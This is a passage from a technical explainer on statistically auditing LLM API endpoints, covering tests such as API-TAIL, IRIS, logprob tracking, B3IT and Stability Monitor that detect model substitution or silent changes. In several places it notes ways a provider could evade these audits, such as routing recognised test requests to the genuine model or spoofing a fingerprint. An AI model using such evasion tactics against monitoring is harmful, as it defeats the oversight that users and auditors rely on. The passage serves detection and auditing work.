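| Local work | About 250 reference responses, or many more to simulate the null hypothesis | 10,000 reference responses, all scored by the reference model |
| Access to the reference | Text, from a local copy or a trusted endpoint | Weights, or full token rankings |
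| Closed models | Yes, with a trusted endpoint | No |
| Weak against | 8-bit copies of many smaller models; changes in which tokens occur together | 8-bit copies of Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B; changes that leave the pooled ranks even |
| Known causes of false alarms | Shifted text, repeated cached answers, different GPU, different settings | Different settings and, to a lesser extent, a different GPU |

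## Detecting a substitute that answers only some requests

A provider can save money by sending only some requests, say one in ten, to a cheaper model and answering the rest with the model it claims to serve. This is hard to detect because most of the responses a tester collects come from the claimed model. Cai and colleagues add that a sophisticated provider might substitute less often when it sees signs of an audit, such as repeated prompts or known benchmark questions.

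### The arithmetic of a mixture

Suppose an endpoint answers a fraction r of requests with a substitute, choosing at random each time. Its output distribution is

Q = (1 − r)P + rR

where P is the reference model's distribution and R the substitute's. Whatever score the tester uses, the endpoint's average differs from the reference's by only r times the difference that a complete substitution would cause. If the reference answers "heads" 50% of the time and the substitute 70%, an endpoint with 10% substitution answers "heads" 52% of the time. The kernel test's distance shrinks even faster because it squares the differences. In this example it falls from 0.08 to 0.0008.

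When a substitute answers a fraction r of requests, the number of requests needed to detect a difference in average score grows as 1/r². Suppose the substitute's average score is one standard deviation above the reference's. For an 80% chance of detection, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 7 requests if the substitute answers all of them, about 620 if it answers 10%, and about 2,500 if it answers 5%.

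Sending more requests doesn't help a tester distinguish substitution from honest differences in settings, which shift the scores of all responses. A slightly higher temperature that raises the average score by a tenth of a standard deviation has the same effect on the average as replacing 10% of responses with ones that score one standard deviation higher on average. A tester who accepts both temperatures must set her threshold above this shift, so the substitution also passes.

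The tester can still distinguish the two cases by looking at individual responses. A change in temperature shifts all of them slightly, whereas 10% substitution leaves nine in ten unchanged and may make the rest very different. The tester can therefore count unusual responses instead of averaging. If 30% of the substitute's responses were of a kind the reference never produces, each request would have a 3% chance of exposing 10% substitution, and 100 requests would expose it 95% of the time. At 5% substitution, she would need about 200 requests, so halving the substituted fraction r only doubles the number of requests. In practice, the reference also produces some unusual responses. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* shows that when these are too common, the number of requests needed again grows as 1/r².

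### How API-TAIL counts unusual responses

In the test from *API-TAIL*, published in October 2026, the tester sends each prompt once and uses the reference model to find the probability of every returned token.

A token's surprisal, s, is minus the logarithm of its probability. The entropy, H, is the average surprisal of tokens that the reference itself would draw at that position, and σ² is the variance of that surprisal. All three depend on the temperature T. The score of a response is its excess surprisal in units of its standard deviation:

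z(T) = Σ_t [s_t(T) − H_t(T)] / √(Σ_t σ_t²(T))

Suppose that at every position the reference samples from three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their surprisals are 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30, so H is 0.90 and σ² is 0.32. A four-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a total surprisal of 4.53, compared with an expected 3.59, and scores 0.83. A response that contains the least likely token three times and the most likely once scores 3.41. Subtracting the entropy keeps the test from penalizing a response merely because its prompt allows many different answers, as a request for a poem does.

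The tester doesn't know the endpoint's temperature, so she calculates the scores at 151 temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and picks the one at which they add up to nearly zero. If the endpoint sampled at 0.5, its responses look too predictable when she scores them at 1, and most scores are negative. Scoring the responses at about 0.5 centers the scores around zero. A repetition penalty or a system prompt has a more complicated effect than a change in temperature, but fitting the temperature corrects for part of it.

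The substitute's responses also shift the fitted temperature slightly. When the substitute answered 10% of requests, the average fitted temperature rose from 0.498 to 0.567 for short responses from one model and from 0.849 to 0.869 for long ones. A response full of tokens to which the reference assigns very low probability still stands out after this change.

Finally, she counts the responses with a score above 3. The threshold for this count is the largest 95th percentile among 16 to 19 allowed configurations, each simulated 2,000 times. With 200 requests, the thresholds were between 5 and 8.

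In an invented example, 1.5% of the reference model's responses and 30% of the substitute's score above 3, and the tester flags an endpoint if more than 7 of 200 responses do. If the substitute answers 10% of requests, the chance that a response scores above 3 is 0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.35%.

| Substituted fraction | Expected count | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1% |
| 5% | 5.85 | 23% |
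| 10% | 8.7 | 64% |
| 25% | 17.25 | more than 99% |

Five percent substitution nearly doubles the expected count but still passes about three times in four.

### What API-TAIL detected

TokenRhythm evaluated the test on commercial endpoints for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. It measured false alarms by simulating 4,000 audits of each of the 26 endpoints it classified as honest, 17 for Qwen and 9 for Gemma. All but three endpoints had false-alarm rates below 1% on both short and long responses. The highest rate was 6.9%, which is above the intended 5% but within the 10% limit TokenRhythm had set. It probably exceeded 5% because that provider's setup was not on the list of allowed configurations.

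To measure the test's power, the paper mixed responses from cheaper models with genuine ones. The table shows how often the test flagged these mixtures using 200 requests. "Short" is the 30-token protocol with fixed settings, and "long" is the 400-token protocol with default settings.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short, 5% | Short, 10% | Short, 25% | Long, 5% | Long, 10% | Long, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
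| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 9% | 33% | 73% | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 11% | 42% | 78% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23% | 73% | 98% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 29% | 83% | 100% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 29% | 89% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
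| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 56% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 54% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

TokenRhythm used Qwen3.6-27B from the outside provider and Gemma-4-26B-A4B as its main substitutes, one for each claimed model. When the substitute answered 10% of requests, power against these two ranged from 33% to 100%. Models from another developer were the easiest to detect, and the previous release of the claimed model was the hardest. Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised the two power figures for Qwen3.6-27B from the outside provider to 62% and 93%.

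But extra requests did not help when the same release came from its developer's platform and the responses were long. Power was at most 7%, even with 400 requests and 25% substitution. A count can reveal a substitute only if its responses exceed the cutoff more often than the reference model's do, and these responses evidently rarely exceeded it. The platform's default settings may be responsible, since a low temperature would make even another model's text look predictable. A provider could exploit this when choosing its substitute's settings.

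These power figures also depend on how TokenRhythm built the mixtures. The substitutes' responses came from real endpoints, but the genuine ones came from a local copy of the claimed model at default settings. A provider with unusual but acceptable settings might produce more or fewer high scores, which would change the power.

Each audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes of scoring on one GPU. The tester has to score the whole vocabulary. When TokenRhythm used only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, its power to detect the main Qwen substitute on long responses fell from 69% to 8%, because the tokens that distinguish a substitute are often outside the top 20.

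### Why the details of the test matter

If the test doesn't fit the temperature, one threshold has to cover every allowed temperature. With the scoring temperature fixed at 1, the power to detect a substitute answering 10% of requests fell to zero in three of the four combinations of model and response length.

The test's power also depends on how the tester fits the temperature. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, gives nearly the same temperature but more weight to responses with high variance. *API-TAIL* gives every response equal weight, so it centers the same scores that it later counts. This leaves fewer high scores under penalties and system prompts. On long Qwen responses, the threshold was 5 with equal weights and 10 with maximum likelihood, and power was 63 percentage points lower with maximum likelihood.

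In a comparison limited to short responses, TokenRhythm calibrated the kernel and rank tests on the same list, and both lost all their power against 10% substitution. Their highest false-alarm rate was 0.5%, so their thresholds were evidently very strict. Both tests compare whole batches, and some allowed configuration probably shifted the batch more than 10% substitution did.

TokenRhythm adapted both tests for this comparison. The kernel test used two responses per prompt from each source, whereas Gao and colleagues used an average of ten. In a separate check with ten responses per prompt, it still detected nothing when the substitute answered up to 25% of requests, although that check covered only two substitutes for Qwen. The rank test is much better at detecting complete replacement. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, it had the highest power of three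 tests across pairs of five open models.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* also found that an adapted rank test was weak against mixtures. With 32 requests, the test made a batch with 20% substitution look more suspicious than an honest batch 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But this experiment used requests for random bits, which are very different from the natural prompts the rank test was designed for. All of API-TAIL's results come from its developer and have not yet been independently replicated.

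The list of allowed configurations mattered as much as the statistics. When TokenRhythm removed the five configurations with penalties, the false-alarm rate for a developer's own endpoint reached 26.9%, but only on short Qwen responses. The highest rate in the other three combinations of model and response length was below 8%.

TokenRhythm excluded ten endpoints from its honest group because they ignored the temperature setting, added a system prompt or used FP4, a 4-bit number format. One Qwen provider documented that it adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged its endpoint 79% of the time on short responses and 99% on long ones. The list included a default system prompt but evidently didn't cover this provider's. Such a result is a false alarm if the tester accepts added prompts, so she should rule out an added prompt before accusing a provider of substitution.

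Endpoints with FP4 weights were flagged at most 1.3% of the time on short responses. On long responses, the three Qwen endpoints were never flagged, while the five Gemma endpoints were flagged between 2% and 53% of the time. Four of those five also ignored the temperature setting, so FP4 may not explain their higher rates. The test was not designed to catch low precision, and its allowed configurations include copies with 4-bit integer weights. A tester who objects to 4-bit service would have to remove those copies and measure the test's power again.

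### Partial substitution of closed models

For closed models, which API-TAIL cannot test, *What the Middleman Delivers* compares an API's answers to factual and reasoning questions with the official endpoint's answers. It tests for a difference in accuracy on 25 questions, each asked five times, chosen because the claimed model usually gets them right and cheaper models often get them wrong.

In simulated mixtures, detection rates depended heavily on which model replaced which. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 10% of the answers, the test flagged 94% of the mixtures if the original model was Claude Opus 5 and 47% if it was GPT-6 Astra. When GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra, replaced Astra's answers, the test flagged none of the mixtures if Luna supplied 10% of the answers, 4% if it supplied a quarter, and 78% if it supplied half. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose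 the questions using the same substitute answers that they later mixed in.

The same study may have found a real case. One reseller's Astra endpoint matched the official one in the first round of tests. In a second round 11 to 18 days later, its accuracy was 25 percentage points below the official endpoint's. It sometimes answered that Super Bowl LX had not yet taken place, and sometimes answered the same questions correctly. This would happen if some requests went to a model with older knowledge. Testers can look for such contradictions by asking each question several times, but the contradictions don't identify the other model or prove that the reseller switched models deliberately.

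### Estimating the substituted fraction with IRIS

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* presented IRIS in July 2026, a test that checks whether r is above zero and also estimates its value. IRIS prompts the model for random strings, such as eight digits, whose biases differ between models. It requires a trusted endpoint but no access to weights.

The tester first collects strings from that endpoint and from models that a provider might use as substitutes. She trains a classifier to estimate the probability that a string came from the reference. Strings for which this probability is unusually low count as "tells". Let a be the share of the reference's strings that are tells, q the share of the substitute's, and f the share she observes at the endpoint. In a mixture, f = (1 − r)a + rq on average, so her estimate is

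r̂ = (f − a) / (q − a)

Suppose, with invented rates again, that a is 5% and q is 65%, and that 18 of 80 strings from the endpoint are tells. Then f is 22.5% and r̂ is 29%. The 95% interval runs from about 14% to 44%, even if she knows a and q exactly. If the substitute is not in her collection, she doesn't know q, but she can set it to its maximum, 100%, which lowers the estimate to 18%.

IRIS also calculates how many requests to send. The tester chooses the smallest fraction she wants to detect, the false-alarm rate and the power. IRIS then uses these and the measured values of a and q to find the number of requests for each kind of string, and selects the kind that needs the fewest. The tester fixes this number before contacting the endpoint under test.

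The researchers tried the test on 17 models available through OpenRouter. They took every ordered pair of models, 272 in all, and mixed real responses from one into responses from the other. For 54 pairs, the two models' tell rates were too close for a reliable test, often because the models were related. The table gives the average power for the remaining 218 pairs, with 80 requests and a significance level of 1%.

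| Substituted fraction | Average power | Average estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 6% |
| 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 20% | 67% | 20% |
| 30% | 85% | 30% |
| 50% | 96% | 50% |

When the substitute was missing from the collection, average power at 30% substitution fell only from 85% to 78%. These averages leave out the 54 difficult pairs. Across all 272 pairs, the test had at least 95% power against 30% substitution for only about half.

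The estimates were accurate on average, but a single audit is less precise. In three live trials where a substitute from the collection answered 30% of requests, IRIS estimated 26%, 30% and 43%. Its 95% intervals contained the true fraction 92% to 93% of the time.

The approximate test's average false-alarm rate was 1.7%, but the rate was above 5% for 8% of pairs and reached 56% for one pair. Most of these cases arose when a fresh sample from the reference contained no tells, so even a few tells at the endpoint looked significant. Replacing the approximate test with an exact one lowered the average rate to 0.65%, though the highest was still 39%. The exact test also reduced power at 30% substitution from 85% to 78%.

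The planned number of requests was often too small. The researchers used IRIS to plan tests with 90% power against 30% substitution, which gave an average of 112 requests. Average power was 73%, and only 18% of the pairs reached the target. The researchers had estimated the tell rates for each pair from only about 33 responses. A tester should collect far more reference responses before relying on the planned number, and check the power with simulated mixtures.

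### What IRIS assumes

IRIS compares the endpoint with one trusted endpoint, not with a list of allowed configurations. It is designed to ignore ordinary temperature changes, but other differences between honest providers can trigger it. Among providers that offered the same open-weight model through OpenRouter, the classifier could tell the two providers apart in 14 of 15 pairs. The 1.7% false-alarm rate comes from comparing an endpoint with its own responses, so the rate may be much higher for an honest provider whose hardware or precision differs from the reference's.

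A provider's gateway could also filter for the test requests and send them to the genuine model. A simple text classifier identified all 13 plain requests for random strings and three of four reworded ones. The researchers suggest asking the model to begin its answer to an ordinary task with a random string. This would make the requests harder to recognize, though a provider that understood their purpose could still do it.

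The calculations assume that the provider decides independently for each request which model will answer. Real routers may keep a customer on one model for a whole session or send a burst of traffic to another. The researchers simulated this with 80 requests and 30% substitution for one pair of models. When the router chose independently each time, the test always detected the substitution, and the 95% interval contained the true fraction 92% of the time. When requests went to the same model in runs averaging 16, the test detected the substitution 77% of the time, and the interval contained the true fraction only 35% of the time. With runs that long, 80 requests include only about five independent choices. The tester can observe more by spreading the requests over many sessions and several days.

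## Watching one endpoint over time

Most users of a closed model have no reference copy, so they have to compare the endpoint's outputs with its own earlier outputs. Cost is the main obstacle, because the tester has to repeat the comparison for as long as she depends on the endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that ran benchmarks on five models four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

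### Tracking log probabilities

If the endpoint returns log probabilities, one token of output per request is enough to monitor it. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly send the letter "x" and request one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. These values vary between identical requests, mainly because of batching and differences between machines. When the team queried GPT-4.1 for two weeks in August 2025, each candidate's log probability fluctuated around a steady average, so their method, logprob tracking, compares averages.

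The tester sends N requests in each of two periods. If a candidate is missing from one response's list, she fills in the lowest log probability on that list, since the true value cannot be higher. She then calculates

S = (1/n) Σ_i |ā_i − b̄_i|

where n is the number of different candidates that appeared in either period, and ā_i and b̄_i are candidate i's average log probabilities in the first and second periods. Suppose three candidates average −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 in the first period and −0.44, −1.35 and −2.38 in the second. The differences are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.03, so S is 0.04. Whether that is a lot depends on how much the values vary within a period. A permutation test, like the one for the kernel test, settles this.

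### TinyChange and the smallest detectable change

To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark of slightly altered models. They made 58 variants of each of five models, which had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Some variants were fine-tuned on 1 to 512 examples. Others lost 0.1% to 100% of their weights or had random noise added to them. The team ran the models with other people's prompts in the same batches, so that the log probabilities varied as they would on a busy server.

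They report the results as AUC, the probability that a comparison between the original and a variant gets a higher score than a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

| Method | AUC | Tokens sent and returned per test | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
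| Kernel test | 0.670 | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

The costs are for hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices. These costs work out to one response per prompt per hour, so a test with ten responses from each period needs 20 hours of data. The 95% intervals for the first two AUCs overlap widely (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944). Logprob tracking may therefore be no more accurate than the algebra questions, but it is more than 2,000 times cheaper.

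Logprob tracking is best known for the claim that it can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is one update of the weights from one example. It was also the most sensitive to deleted weights, reaching an AUC of 0.9 with at most about a thousandth of them deleted, compared with a sixteenth for the algebra questions and half for the kernel test. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a few small added matrices. In the smallest model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step.

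These experiments all used one type of GPU. A commercial endpoint may spread requests over several types, and the extra variation could hide a change as small as one fine-tuning step.

### Suspected changes on live endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each hour they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They flagged a change if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, and none occurred on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI.

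The rule is much less sensitive than the laboratory test. S reaches 1.0 only when a typical candidate's probability rises or falls by a factor of about 2.7, so the rule would almost certainly miss a single fine-tuning step. It might also miss a gradual rollout, because it compares each day only with the day before.

The number of false alarms is unknown because no provider confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks did not answer the team's questions. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said that it makes changes regularly.

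A provider can also make the method harder to use. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, which makes the method more expensive. A provider that recognized the "x" requests could send them to an unchanged copy of the model. Because the method checks only the first token, it may also miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that makes answers end sooner.

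### Border inputs

Most endpoints return no log probabilities. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called B3IT. It also uses only one token per response, but it selects prompts called border inputs, for which two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the most probable next token.

Suppose only two tokens matter and the first one's logit is higher by g. At temperature T, the endpoint returns the first token with probability

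p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

If the tokens are tied, g is 0 and each appears half the time at any temperature above zero. If an update to the weights then raises g to 0.02, the first token's share rises to only 50.5% at temperature 1, but to 55% at 0.1 and 88% at 0.01. If g had started at 4, the first token would appear practically every time at 0.1 and 0.01, both before and after the update.

The paper proves a general version of this. It measures how detectable a small change is by a squared signal-to-noise ratio, which for two tokens equals

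p(1 − p) × (δ / T)²

where δ is the change in g. The number of requests a test needs is inversely proportional to this ratio. If the tokens are tied, p(1 − p) is 1/4, and the ratio grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. If one token leads, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, and the ratio falls to zero. In the example, with δ = 0.02 and a known starting share of 50%, an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level takes about 62,000 requests at temperature 1 but only about 620 at temperature 0.1.

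Rounding makes some logits exactly equal, although exact ties should almost never happen in theory. Batch noise also makes near ties resolve differently from one request to the next. A tester can therefore find border inputs by sending many one-token prompts, three times each at temperature 0, and keeping those that get more than one answer. She then samples each border input 50 times to record its usual answers.

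The simplest way to test for a change later is to look for a token that appears in one period and never in the other. But if two tokens are equally likely, three new responses will all be the same a quarter of the time, and this rule would raise a false alarm. Ten new responses would reduce the rate to about 0.2%. Chauvin and colleagues instead took three new responses to each of five border inputs and averaged the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the token frequencies in the two periods. An input that goes from an even split between two tokens to only one of them has a distance of 0.5.

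On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The kernel test reached 0.61 for the same money and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. For a single fine-tuning step, B3IT's AUC was 0.87, which is impressive for a method that uses only text but too low for reliable detection. If the scores followed normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.87 would mean a power of about 48% at a 5% false-alarm rate.

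The researchers searched 131 inexpensive endpoints for border inputs and found at least one on 78% of them. An earlier search also found them for closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the method needs a low temperature, so it loses its advantage on newer models that ignore the temperature setting. It also requires access to the first token the model generates, so it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning.

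The team monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change as persistent if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI confirmed one of these changes in its January 29 changelog, where it wrote that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 would go to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model. The rule would probably miss a fault that affects only a minority of requests, like the 2025 bugs at Anthropic that degraded up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests.

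### The false alarms of repeated testing

A monitor gives chance a new opportunity to cause a false alarm every time it runs. If the endpoint never changes and a tester runs an independent test every day at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 79%

The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so she would flag the endpoint only if a daily p-value fell below 0.17%. This keeps the probability of any false alarm in the 30 days to at most 5%, even if the tests are not independent. A test that compares average scores then needs about 2.3 times as many requests per day to keep 80% power against the same change. A permutation test also needs at least 599 random shuffles, because fewer cannot produce a p-value that low.

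The tester has to set the correction in advance for a fixed number of tests. After day 30 she has used up her 5%, so the guarantee no longer holds if she continues. Hourly testing makes the problem worse because 720 tests in 30 days require a threshold of 0.007%.

### Tests that stay valid at every look

A sequential test lets the tester look at the data as often as she likes and stop whenever she wants. One way to build such a test is to treat it as a series of bets against the null hypothesis. Suppose the endpoint used to answer "heads" half the time, and the tester suspects that it now does so 70% of the time. She starts with a wealth of 1. After each "heads" she multiplies it by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and after each "tails" by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so she cannot expect to profit. A result known as Ville's inequality then guarantees that

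Pr(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

If she raises an alarm when her wealth reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false one is at most 5%, however often she checks. If the endpoint has switched to 70%, she needs slightly under 40 responses on average to detect it. A fixed-sample test with 80% power needs about as many, so in this case she loses little by using a test that lets her keep checking. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio, which goes back to work by the statistician Abraham Wald in 1945.

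Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use betting to monitor one behavior at a time, such as toxicity. A scoring program rates each response between 0 and 1. For every prompt, the test multiplies the tester's wealth by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

where b is the score of the baseline model's response and b′ the score of the current model's. The function φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier batches which scores have become more or less common. If the behavior hasn't changed, the two φ terms cancel out on average.

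The tolerance ε lets the tester ignore small differences. With ε = 0, any change in the distribution of scores counts. Richter and colleagues estimated that changing Llama 3 8B's sampling settings moved its toxicity scores by a distance of 0.0038, and used that distance as a strict tolerance. Over 1,000 prompts, this tolerance divides the tester's wealth by e^3.8, or about 45, so her wealth can grow large only if the difference exceeds the tolerance.

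They tested the method at the 5% level on three models whose safety training they had removed by fine-tuning, keeping ten checkpoints of each. With zero tolerance and up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. Replacing Llama 3 with a better translation model triggered the test in nearly every run after 100 samples.

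The test needs a good scoring program and will probably miss a change that appears only on rare prompts, such as a backdoor. It also needs responses from the baseline model, which may no longer be available after an update, so a tester should collect many beforehand. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, suggests monitoring other scores in a similar way, including refusals and users' corrections. These scores can come from ordinary traffic, but without a fixed set of prompts, an alarm may mean only that users have started asking different questions.

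### Stability Monitor

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) combines a fixed set of prompts with sequential testing. Its system, Stability Monitor, sends 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours. It converts the first token of each answer into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that related tokens get similar numbers. The 800 vectors from each round form a fingerprint.

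To compare two fingerprints, the system calculates the energy distance for each prompt and adds up the results:

D = 2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

Here X and X′ are vectors from the first fingerprint, Y and Y′ are vectors from the second, ‖X − Y‖ is the distance between two vectors, and E is the average. The energy distance is closely related to the kernel test's MMD. If the vectors for "heads" and "tails" are 1 apart, a change from 50% to 70% "heads" gives D = 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.42 = 0.08, the same as the MMD with the Hamming kernel. With more tokens, the two measures differ, because in the energy distance a switch from "Sure" to "Certainly" counts for less than a switch from "Sure" to "No".

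A permutation test turns D into a p-value. The system compares every new fingerprint with the same baseline, accumulates evidence from the successive p-values, and declares a change when the evidence passes a threshold. The latest fingerprint then becomes the new baseline.

Leshin and colleagues tested the system on a model they served themselves, taking a fingerprint every hour. When they changed the model family, model version, inference backend or precision (from 16 to 8 bits), the system detected the change at the next fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. It raised no false alarms, but the experiment was too small to establish a false-alarm rate.

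Using the same baseline for every comparison is a possible weakness. If the first fingerprint is unusual by chance, every later comparison will look suspicious, and evidence that builds up over many rounds may reflect that one bad sample. A larger baseline would reduce this risk.

Leshin and colleagues also compared providers of the open-weight model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. In data from November 27 and 28, 2025, each provider's fingerprints were closer to one another than to any other provider's, so a fingerprint could be used to identify the provider. Over that month, nearly every fingerprint from DeepInfra triggered a change event, while those from Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. DeepInfra's result points more to constant variation, perhaps from routing requests between different machines, than to a long series of updates.

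Stability Monitor uses many more requests than B3IT, but it works with the same prompts on every endpoint. B3IT's border inputs are specific to one model. A border input for one model had only 7% higher odds than other prompts of being a border input for a different model, so the tester may have to search for new ones after every change.

### Dating a change

The betting test above is less suited to long-term monitoring because the tester slowly loses her wealth while the endpoint is stable. After 100 responses from an unchanged endpoint in the "heads" example, she typically has less than a thousandth of it left. If the endpoint then changes, she needs about 140 more responses to reach a wealth of 20, compared with fewer than 40 if she had just started.

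She can avoid this by opening a new bet at regular intervals and adding up the value of all her bets. Suppose she collects ten responses a day, stakes one new unit each morning, and raises an alarm when the total reaches 100. The table gives an invented example.

| Day | "Heads" out of 10 | Total value of all bets | Value on day 10 of the bet opened that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
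| 2 | 6 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.6 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.6 | 25.6 |
| 6 | 5 | 1.1 | 26.2 |
| 7 | 7 | 4.7 | 62.7 |
| 8 | 8 | 30.4 | 27.5 |
| 9 | 6 | 30.6 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 8 | 167.9 | 5.3 |

The alarm goes off on day 10. The bet opened on day 7 is worth the most, so the best estimate is that the endpoint changed between the collections on days 6 and 7. But the bets from days 5, 6 and 8 are each worth more than a third as much, so the tester should report a range of dates. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) gives a method for calculating such a range with a stated level of confidence. The method works after an alarm from any sequential detector and needs no assumption about how the endpoint behaves after the change. In simulations, the ranges contained the true date slightly more often than the stated level.

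Unlike a single betting test, this kind of monitor guarantees a minimum average time until a false alarm, called the average run length. *E-detectors* (2022) shows that an alarm threshold of 1/α keeps the average run length at 1/α updates or more. With daily updates, a threshold of 100 means at least 100 days on average. A tester who updates her bets hourly and accepts one false alarm a year would set the threshold at 8,760. If she doesn't know what the new behavior will look like, she can run several detectors, each tuned to a different change, and use the average of their totals.

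*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) names average run length and detection delay as measures of a change detector's performance. A long average run length still allows some early false alarms. With a threshold of 100, the chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days can be as high as 30%. Raising the threshold to 600 lowers this limit to 5%, the same as for the corrected daily tests, but delays the alarm after a real change. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) also notes that strict control of the false-alarm probability often means a longer delay.

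Logprob tracking offers a simpler way to estimate the date of a change. S compares two neighboring windows of responses, so it should be highest when the boundary between them falls at the change. The tester can then look for an entry in the provider's changelog near that time, as the B3IT team did with Together AI. More frequent requests make the estimate more precise.

### What an alarm means

An alarm from any of these monitors means the outputs have probably changed, but the cause may be harmless. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged an endpoint run by Parasail. The company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. A new GPU or software library can also trigger an alarm, and more sensitive monitors will raise such alarms more often. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose even these changes, since they can affect reproducibility.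 To find out whether the endpoint still serves the claimed model, a tester has to follow up with tests that can distinguish a change in weights from a change in settings.

A record without alarms doesn't show that the endpoint served the claimed model at the start. The tester should therefore compare the endpoint with a trusted reference, if one exists, on the day she collects her baseline. She should also keep that first baseline after every alarm, because a monitor that always replaces its baseline with the latest fingerprint can record a series of changes without showing how much the endpoint has changed since the start.

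## Telling a different model from different settings

When a test finds a mismatch, the provider may be running another model or the claimed model with different settings. To tell which, the tester can also check a fingerprint, a set of responses that identifies a model and should stay nearly the same when the temperature, system prompt or hardware changes.

### Two tests with opposite aims

An equality test, such as the kernel or rank test, should detect small changes, while a fingerprint should be unaffected by them, so the two need different thresholds. *One Token Is Enough* measures the distance between models' one-word answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The median distance was 0.14 between two samples from the same model, 0.23 between two providers of the same model, and 0.46 between different models. A threshold of 0.2 would flag more than half of the changes of provider. A threshold of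 0.4 would accept most of those changes as the same model, but also some pairs of different models.

By running both kinds of test, the tester can narrow down the cause.

| | Fingerprint matches the claimed model | Fingerprint does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Equality test does not reject** | No sign of a difference, within the power of both tests | Conflicting results: low power, a false alarm, or a change between the two tests |
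| **Equality test rejects** | Probably different settings, precision, backend or system prompt; possibly a fine-tuned copy or close relative | Probably a different base model, if the fingerprint tolerates the likely changes of settings |

The condition in the last cell matters most, so before relying on a mismatch, the tester should run the fingerprint on her own reference with a different temperature, a system prompt and lower precision. If the reference fails to match itself, a mismatch at the endpoint could also come from a harmless difference in settings. If the two tests give conflicting results, she should repeat both on fresh responses, alternating requests between them. A determined provider can also spoof a fingerprint, so a match does not prove that the models are the same.

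### Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting

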